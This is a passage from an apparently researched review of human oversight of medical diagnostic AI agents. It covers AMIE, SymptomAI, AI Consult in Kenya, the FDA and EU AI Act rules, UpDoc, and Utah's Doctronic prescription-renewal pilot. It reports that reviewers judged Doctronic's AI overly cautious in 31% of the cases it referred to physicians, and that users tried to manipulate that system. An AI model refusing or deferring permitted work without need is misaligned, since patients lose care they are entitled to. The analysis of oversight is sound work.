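These limits also hold only if the supervisors recognised every chat that needed a stop. If supervisors typically notice only half of such chats, the true rate across all 100 could be about 6%. The researchers planted no errors to test this, and each supervisor watched only about 14 chats on average. The study therefore shows that supervisors rarely saw a reason to step in, but not how reliably they would step in if a chat were dangerous.

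The patients knew someone was watching, which may have changed their behavior. The researchers suggest, for example, that patients were probably less likely to challenge AMIE with material from the internet. None of the patients needed emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE would send a real patient with an emergency to hospital in time.

### How good AMIE's diagnoses were

A chat could finish without being stopped even if AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong, as it was in 43 of the 98 cases the researchers analysed. This risk was acceptable in the study because each patient was about to see a doctor.

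Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's records. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, among the first three in 75% and among the first seven in 90%. The 90% figure is relevant if a doctor will consider the whole list, and the 56% figure if an agent has to name one diagnosis, although such an agent would normally order tests first.

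In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis. The diagnosis often rested on the judgement of the doctor who saw the patient, and that doctor may have read AMIE's list first. Some of the agreement between AMIE's list and the final diagnosis could therefore reflect AMIE's influence on the doctor. Accuracy was slightly, but not significantly, lower in the 46 cases with a confirming test.

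Other internists compared AMIE's differentials and management plans with those of the clinic's doctors, without labels showing which was which:

| | AMIE better | Equal | Doctor better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 13 | 67 | 18 |
| Management plan | 25 | 47 | 26 |

The doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. The doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record, whereas AMIE had only the chat. Many of the doctors had also read AMIE's transcript, so the comparison doesn't show how good their plans would have been without it.

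Despite considerable effort to disguise the source, the raters could partly tell the two apart. They offered a guess in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases). Any prejudice for or against AI could therefore have affected the ratings.

AMIE's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. It rose during the chat whether or not the leading diagnosis was right, and AMIE's uncertainty did not differ significantly between cases it diagnosed correctly and cases it didn't. AMIE's differential improved as it asked more questions in the chats that ended with the right diagnosis, but in the others it was about as accurate at the end as at the start. Another Gemini model graded the intermediate differentials, so the turn-by-turn results are less certain than the final ones.

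This casts doubt on any plan to defer cases when the agent reports low confidence. Such a rule worked fairly well for Decision2Care on replayed records, but that system had access to test results and calculated its confidence differently. A hospital would therefore need to test the rule at the point in the episode where it would be used.

### What patients, doctors and supervisors thought

Patients viewed AI more positively after the chat, and still did after seeing the doctor. In interviews, they praised AMIE's plain language and detailed questions. However, fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. The patients had volunteered and received at least $25, so they may have been more open to AI than the clinic's other patients.

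The doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of these, they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary. For the other 44, they found preparing with AMIE's help useful 75% of the time, and 57% of the time they thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did. They rated it somewhat harmful once. In interviews, doctors said they spent less of the visit collecting information and more of it checking what AMIE had collected, although some disliked having to review the same patient more than once.

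The 16 unread transcripts show a risk of asynchronous oversight. If reading the transcript had been the only safeguard, about a quarter of the surveyed visits would have had none. The transcripts went unread partly because of a delay while research staff stored each one securely and emailed it to the doctor. A hospital could avoid that delay by connecting the agent to its record system, but it would still need to give doctors time to read the transcripts.

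Five of the supervisors also gave interviews. They had mainly observed. They thought AMIE was thorough and asked suitable follow-up questions, but warned that clinicians might rely on it too much or fixate on its suggested diagnoses.

### SymptomAI and the value of a full interview

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, studied a much larger group without live supervision. They offered Google's SymptomAI to users of the Fitbit app in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. Each person was randomly assigned one of five interview styles:

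1. An open chat in which the user decided what to mention.
2. A fixed set of standard medical history questions.
3. The same topics, with freedom to skip irrelevant questions.
4. Questions of the agent's own choice, with a differential after every turn.
5. Questions of the agent's own choice, with a differential only at the end.

The agent counted as correct if its first five diagnoses included the right one. On average, the four styles with an interview were 27.6% more accurate than the open chat. Breda and colleagues point out that the main consumer chatbots work like the open chat and can suggest a diagnosis without asking questions first.

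The two styles based on standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the two in which the agent chose its own questions. This difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that letting the agent choose helps at this stage. A standard list is also easier to oversee, because a clinician can approve it before any patient uses it, and a reviewer can quickly see which question the agent skipped. A hospital could, for example, add a question about recent surgery for everyone with chest pain. A fixed list is less suitable once test results come in, because the next question then depends on them.

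The interview is valuable because most people do not know which details matter to a doctor, so an agent that does not ask about a recent operation will often not hear about it. Breda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models had the right condition among their first three suggestions for about 95% of written cases. When laypeople described the same kind of case to the models in their own words, accuracy fell to about 35%.

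The accuracy figures depend on what users reported. Only 1,228 people, or 9%, supplied a diagnosis from a health professional, and some of these diagnoses may have been outdated or misunderstood. Some people may have known their diagnosis before the chat and described their symptoms accordingly. Those who recovered without seeing a clinician had no diagnosis to report, so the study provides little evidence of how often SymptomAI alarms people with harmless complaints.

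In a separate group of 1,509 people from a general survey panel, SymptomAI was right in 72.6% of cases, compared with 77.7% among the Fitbit users. The result seems to hold beyond people who own a fitness tracker, although both groups reported their own diagnoses.

For each of 517 conversations, two clinicians also wrote their own differential diagnoses from the transcript, and a third compared these with SymptomAI's without knowing who had written which. When only one of the two, SymptomAI or the clinician, had the right diagnosis, it was SymptomAI about 72% of the time.

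The clinicians could not ask the patients anything themselves, so this does not show that SymptomAI is better than a doctor who sees the patient. But a physician who reviews an agent's finished interview is in the same position. The clinicians did about as well as SymptomAI when they felt confident in their diagnosis, and worse when they did not. An unsure reviewer would therefore probably do better to contact the patient than to replace the agent's diagnosis with their own.

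Participants saw the possible diagnoses, but the consent form described the study as research, not medical care. The main outcome was accuracy, so the results don't show whether anyone put off seeing a doctor because of SymptomAI's output.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

In the Kenyan trial, a clinician made the diagnosis and the AI checked it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice that the officer is free to ignore.

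The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and family physicians who did not know which officers had used AI judged the reported events.

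Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

The adjusted result favours AI even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it, possibly because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. If treatment failed more often, for unrelated reasons, at clinics with many patients in the AI group, the raw comparison would hide a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused.

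The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The results make a reduction that large unlikely but can't rule out a smaller one, which could still be worthwhile for a tool that costs about four cents per patient.

AI Consult improved what officers wrote down. Family physicians reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI as without it (interval 1.28 to 2.36). The result for treatment plans was similar. However, officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care.

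An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. Fewer errors may not lead to fewer treatment failures, because many common infections clear up whatever the diagnosis or treatment. Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and credited AI Consult with helping her catch a defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect. If she had sent the child home, the trial might have counted the visit as a success if the child seemed well for two weeks.

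### How the officers responded to alerts

The family physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts, which AI Consult displays when it classifies something in the notes as wrong or harmful. They rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0% and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's response was justified in 28.4% of cases.

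The officer ignored the alert in only 232 cases, so most of the 716 unjustified responses came when the officer followed the advice at least in part. Even if the physicians objected to all 232 of those cases and to all 195 cases of full compliance, the other 289 unjustified responses must be among the 573 cases of partial compliance. The physicians therefore judged at least half of the partial responses unjustified. Counting how often clinicians react to a warning would make such a system look much more effective than it is.

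A hospital might want software to monitor a diagnostic agent and alert a clinician when something looks wrong. The Kenyan results suggest that a good alert is not enough, because the clinician may act on only the easy part of it. The comparison is imperfect, since these officers were receiving criticism of their own work and might respond more readily to criticism of a machine's work.

The review also found that the advice was clearly unsafe and inappropriate in 11 of the 1,000 alerts, and the officer was the only safeguard during the visit. Because the physicians examined only red alerts, this part of the study does not show how often AI Consult gave a green signal to notes with a serious mistake.

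During the trial, 27 patients went into hospital and six died. Independent reviewers found that AI Consult had caused none of these events. But according to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite, detecting a modest difference in such rare outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients, so even this trial was far too small to rule out rare harms.

### What it would cost to watch every chat

A supervisor who watches one chat at a time is busy for at least as long as each chat lasts. In the AMIE study, supervisors also helped patients set up screen sharing and spoke to them after the chat. Older patients took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had more medical history to report.

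The table estimates the physician time needed for different numbers of conversations. The figures for live oversight assume a 20-minute chat and five minutes of discussion afterwards. The figures for reading transcripts later are based on SymptomAI's evaluation, in which clinicians spent more than 250 hours on 517 cases. With three clinicians per case, each review took about ten minutes.

| Conversations | Watching live | Reading afterwards |
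|---|---|---|
| 100, as in the AMIE study | 42 hours | 17 hours |
| 1,452, all urgent visits at that clinic during the study | 605 hours | 242 hours |
| 13,917, as in the SymptomAI study | 5,799 hours | 2,320 hours |

Watching all of SymptomAI's conversations live would take one physician more than three years. Reading them afterwards would take less than half as long, and perhaps less still, because the clinicians in the study also spent time writing differentials and rating the material. However, a physician who reads a conversation afterwards can't interrupt it.

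Live supervision makes least sense where clinicians are scarce. The median visit in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, so an officer could see two patients in the time it takes to supervise one 20-minute chat and the discussion that follows. AI Consult added little to the length of a visit because the treating officer did the checking, but it still requires a clinician for every patient.

One physician could watch four chats at once, which would cut supervision time to about a quarter. However, on the same assumptions, AMIE's supervisors made only one remark for every 14 hours of watching. A physician following four chats would have to notice a rare problem in one while reading the other three. The study did not test whether physicians can do this, and the evidence on automation bias gives little reason to expect that they can.

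Supervising a random tenth of the chats would take even less staff time and could help a hospital estimate how often problems occur. But about nine out of ten dangerous chats would have no supervisor to protect the patient.

Live supervision is more practical at the start. Supervising about 300 chats would take about 125 hours of physician time, and if none had to be stopped, the upper limit for the true rate of stops would be roughly 1%. The hospital could then limit live supervision to patients at higher risk, such as those with chest pain, and review the other chats before giving any advice. It would need to repeat the initial supervision after a major change to the agent, including a new underlying model.

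### The planned study of MAI-DxO

AMIE, SymptomAI and AI Consult left test ordering to people. Some software already makes treatment decisions within limits set by clinicians. UpDoc, for example, gives insulin doses to adults with type 2 diabetes, according to the Hindustan Times. But UpDoc's patients already have a diagnosis, so its use provides little evidence about agents that must make one.

Libnanews reports that Microsoft has announced a prospective study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess, in which patients will interact directly with the system. Microsoft has not released any results. Mediafax's Romanian report *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas* points out that nobody has yet validated the technology for autonomous diagnosis in hospitals.

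Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, nevertheless expects major deployments in 2027, according to an interview with The Verge reported in *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). The AMIE study included only 100 chats and took about 11 months from its first patients to publication. If the MAI-DxO study started in November 2026 and took as long, its results would appear around October 2027, possibly after the first deployments.

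The study's value for oversight will depend largely on whether the hospital carries out the tests that MAI-DxO requests. If physicians order tests as usual and the system only gives its opinion, the study will add to the evidence on history-taking and diagnosis. If the hospital does act on the requests, researchers could record each order, the supervising physician's decision and the patient's condition some weeks later. They could then calculate how often supervisors corrected the agent's mistakes and how often they blocked a useful test. None of the studies described here has measured either of these with real patients.

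The stopping criteria from the AMIE study allow a supervisor to interrupt a conversation that may cause harm. An agent that orders tests can also cause harm by ending the work-up too soon, so the supervisor would also have to approve the decision to end it.

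## What regulators and medical bodies require of human review

A hospital that wants a clinician to approve an agent's decision to stop testing will have to make that rule itself, because US and EU law cover oversight only in more general terms. Which US rules apply depends partly on whether a clinician can check the basis for the software's advice. EU rules will require that someone can understand, override and stop the system.

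### Advice that a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some programs that advise clinicians, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The agency issued this non-binding guidance on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. A program is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

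- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct their judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

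These conditions allow for a wide range of software that only advises. A program that ranks diagnostic tests for a doctor to consider can be exempt. The FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules against an otherwise eligible program that gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The program may name a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable and the doctor reviews and finalizes it.

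An agent that proposes one test at a time to a doctor, who then decides whether to order it, might therefore fall outside the device rules. An agent that orders tests and decides on its own when to stop testing almost certainly would not, because it makes the decisions that the exemption leaves to the doctor. The exemption also doesn't cover recommendations to patients. A commercial product that told patients their possible diagnoses, as AMIE did in the Boston clinic, would probably count as a device.

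The condition about independent review also fits a diagnostic agent poorly because the agent decides during the episode what information it needs. The FDA recommends that developers list the medical information a program needs and that the program flag missing data, which works if the list is fixed. But if an agent never generates a question about surgery for the woman with chest pain, it has no empty field to flag.

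Her chest pain would also count against the exemption. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a proper review. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance drops most of the language that made such software fail the condition about recommendations, and instead considers time pressure under the independent-review condition. The FDA also says that automation bias can make clinicians fail to act because nothing prompted them to, and an agent that stops too early is likely to have this effect.

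The exemption requires that clinicians have an opportunity to review the program's recommendations. Developers may need to run usability tests in some cases, but they don't have to show how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. A program whose users caught only one error in ten could qualify if it clearly displayed its sources and reasoning.

Software that does not qualify for the exemption is not banned, but its developer must follow the device rules, and the FDA can then ask for evidence of safety and effectiveness. The agency has not yet settled what it will require for generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, was open for comment until 19 October 2026 and proposes no policy changes.

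The paper's ideas would still matter for diagnostic agents. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, describes a scale of autonomy that runs from information that doesn't direct anyone's actions to fully autonomous action. An agent that orders its own tests would be near the top. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, compares the proposed testing to how physicians qualify, with benchmark tests similar to board exams followed by confirmation in real clinical use.

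Such tests would produce evidence about the agent, but not necessarily about how the agent and its reviewer perform together. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology department, calls for approval pathways that evaluate the two as one system. It cites a Stanford study in which researchers combined the best available AI agent for each subtask of diagnosis. This combination was right in 67.7% of cases, while a system of weaker agents that worked together better was right in 77.4%. A good agent and a good physician could also work poorly together, and the g-AMIE reviewers' edits suggest this is a realistic concern.

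### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out the human oversight required for high-risk systems. These include AI-based medical devices that an outside body has to assess before sale. EU device law requires such an assessment for most diagnostic software, so a diagnostic agent would almost certainly be high-risk.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the developer must enable the people in charge to:

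- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A stop button alone is not enough to halt a diagnostic agent safely. If a clinician stops the agent after a nurse has taken blood but before the result arrives, someone has to receive that result and know why the agent requested it. The stop procedure would need to produce a hand-over listing the pending tests, the current differential and the name of the person taking over.

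The provision on automation bias is weak because it requires only awareness. In the Pakistani trial, even trained physicians did much worse when the advice was partly wrong. Article 26 adds that the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum rate for catching errors, but the word "effectively" gives regulators some room to demand evidence that oversight works.

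The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, a requirement the Act does not apply to diagnoses.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply to medical devices yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices. The amendment postponed the duties for other high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

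Europe already allows at least one diagnostic system, ChestLink, to report some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink has the CE mark that products need for sale in the EU. *Beyond autonomy* gives its sensitivity as 99.9% and says it handled 36.4% of normal cases by itself. ChestLink only has to decide whether an image is clearly normal, and it can leave every other image to a radiologist. It doesn't choose tests or name a disease.

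### UpDoc: insulin doses within a clinician's limits

The FDA cleared UpDoc, the insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, on 23 December 2025 as a class II device, the middle of three risk classes. According to the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (FDA, 2025), a clinician first sets the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician also decides how the app should respond to non-emergency low or high blood sugar.

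The patient then reports blood glucose, meals and symptoms to the app by voice or text. The law firm Steptoe explains that a language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

This makes oversight in advance unusually effective, because a clinician can limit the harm from an error without having to notice it. Suppose a clinician sets a maximum dose of 30 units. If the patient reports a blood glucose of 110 and the language model records 210, the algorithm may calculate too high a dose, but it can't recommend more than 30 units.

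A diagnostic agent has no equivalent of a maximum dose. A hospital can limit which tests the agent orders and how much it spends, but those limits don't prevent the harm from a missed disease, which comes from the tests and treatment the patient never gets. With UpDoc, each new glucose reading also gives another chance to notice that the plan isn't working.

The FDA cleared UpDoc because it was substantially equivalent to an older insulin program, the d-Nav System. The clinical studies section of the clearance summary reads "Not applicable". The agency accepted software documentation and studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks safely. These studies are evidence that clinicians can set the limits correctly, but not that they would notice a bad instruction later. For a fixed calculation with a maximum dose, that evidence may be enough.

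The clearance also lets the company make some changes without a new application, such as adjusting the highest dose a clinician can set or adding ways to enter data. Every change must pass all the planned software tests and leave the dosing calculation as it is. A diagnostic agent could not easily get the same permission, because replacing its language model might change any of its decisions.

### Utah's prescription renewals

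In Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic interviews patients who want to renew a prescription and decides whether to approve the renewal. The law does not normally allow this, but the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the legal requirements and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. The AI may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It must check the patient's identity and prescription, then ask about side effects, other drugs, allergies, new medical events and whether the treatment still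 works. If the answers conflict or the case is complex, a physician takes over. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time.

Physician review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What the review can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | The prescription itself |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The rest of the treatment, if someone reaches the patient |
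| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Mostly the care of future patients |

Accounts of these terms differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, which would be far more than 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will sample only 10% of cases in phase two, but the signed agreement requires review of all 1,000 patients in that phase. The difference is large enough that the state should clarify it.

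Utah's pilot was still in phase one after seven months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They judged the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it referred.

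When a reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare reported that at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. The second physician therefore agreed with the AI's recommendation in about two thirds of the disputed cases. The first reviewers may have been too cautious, or the second may have approved renewals on too little information.

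The agreement rates are encouraging but weak evidence of safety. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged only the information the AI had collected. The state has started an independent review, which would be more useful if it included planted cases in which renewal would be dangerous.

Another status report, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that after about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system. The department did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

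The agreement comes closer to requiring evidence than the FDA's exemption does, because Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the AI. But it sets no minimum score for the AI to reach before review decreases. Even if 250 renewals contained no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. In phase three, if one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, it would take 10,000 to 20,000 renewals, on average, for one to appear in the physicians' sample.

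In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, arguing in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the program was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every decision. That conclusion needs evidence that the physicians catch dangerous renewals.

A renewal is still a much narrower task than a diagnosis. Another clinician has already chosen the drug, the approved list has about 190 medicines, and the AI can use the same checklist for every patient. But the list includes nitroglycerin, a drug for chest pain from heart disease. A patient who needs it more often than before may have a new problem, and a safe system must detect that the request is no longer routine.

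### How central physicians should be

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants physicians to remain central to all patient care. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes the framework that the AMA released with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026. The two organisations expect individual tasks to change, but leave human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology to physicians. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said that physicians have to be in the loop and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

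He is probably right about what most patients want. But the woman with chest pain needs a physician who notices the missing question, and requiring a physician's involvement doesn't ensure that. The AMA's position would be stronger if it included a standard for how well the review has to work.

Former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and others argued for more autonomy in a *JAMA* opinion piece that same week. As Owens reports, they think generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information, diagnosing, choosing diagnostic tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some, maybe many, medical workflows by 2030. They also argue that a human in the loop can make outcomes worse and that physicians will lose skills as they rely on AI.

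The arithmetic of review supports part of this argument, because review can make an accurate agent's results worse. But the evidence that agents choose tests well comes from simulations and old records. Until a study with real patients shows the same, it is too early to remove the reviewer from diagnosis, but researchers can already measure whether the reviewer helps.

Access to care is a better argument for autonomy. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic said that all but five of the state's counties had a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Without an agent, a patient who can't reach a doctor may get no diagnosis, and a rule that requires a physician for every case would not help.

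Where there are no doctors, an agent cannot refer decisions to one, and there may be no laboratory to run the tests it orders. Writing about India in the Hindustan Times, the physician Rajiva Gupta sees a role for AI where specialists are scarce but warns against AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. He would automate low-risk administration first and add clinical tasks only after testing and audit among Indian patients. Requiring such evidence seems more useful than requiring a doctor everywhere or dropping that requirement wherever doctors are scarce.

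In an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the physicians Parsons and Rodman give a different reason for keeping a clinician (summarized in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and records. But choosing what to do next means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and they argue that somebody has to answer for that choice. In their words, ownership of the decision "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome.

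Parsons and Rodman count the choice of tests and follow-up as part of managing the patient, so their argument applies to those parts of a diagnostic agent's work too. Under the threshold rule, whether to stop testing depends on how much harm a missed disease or an unnecessary treatment would do to this patient. If clinicians must own management decisions, they must own the decision to stop testing, and merely signing the final diagnosis would not meet Parsons and Rodman's condition.

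Under Utah's agreement, the state will not discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber for the AI's renewals and has no direct contact with the patient. This clinician doesn't have to reason about the decision and has little professional stake in it. The protection may not cover a physician who actually reviews a renewal, because that physician is more than the named prescriber.

### Who answers for a missed diagnosis

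Suppose a physician approves a program's diagnosis of a strained muscle in a woman with chest pain, and she turns out to have a dangerous disease. Owens notes that liability for AI errors remains largely unsettled. Under ordinary American malpractice law, a court would generally ask whether the physician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. Following the program's advice would not by itself be a defence.

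The answer would then depend on how the agent went wrong. If it misread a positive test and the original report was in the file, the physician could have found the error and would probably be responsible for missing it. If the agent never asked about surgery, the physician would also have a weak defense, because a careful doctor asks about recent operations when chest pain could come from a blood clot. If the test itself gave a false result and the work-up was otherwise reasonable, perhaps nobody was negligent.

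The hospital may be liable too, especially if it employs the physician or allowed too little time for review. The patient can also try to claim against the developer. In the EU, this will become easier under the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent.

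Utah's agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic. The company also has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But TechTarget reports that the legal scholar Michelle Mello finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. She also warns that developers may change a system after adoption with less scrutiny than it received at first. Doctronic already hopes to add more drugs and says it can tune the AI to approve more of the cases it now passes to physicians.

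Signing off can therefore leave a physician responsible for an omission they had little chance of seeing. That is unfair to the physician, and it may not protect patients either, because a reviewer who fears blame for a missed disease has a reason to order extra tests and overturn correct diagnoses. It would make more sense for the developer to be responsible for results the agent misread and questions it failed to ask, and for the physician to be responsible for errors that a careful review, with enough time, would have found.

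If the agent diagnoses a patient without deferring to a clinician, no clinician has signed the diagnosis. The hospital and the developer therefore have to agree in advance which of them is responsible for a mistake, and they need insurance that covers it.
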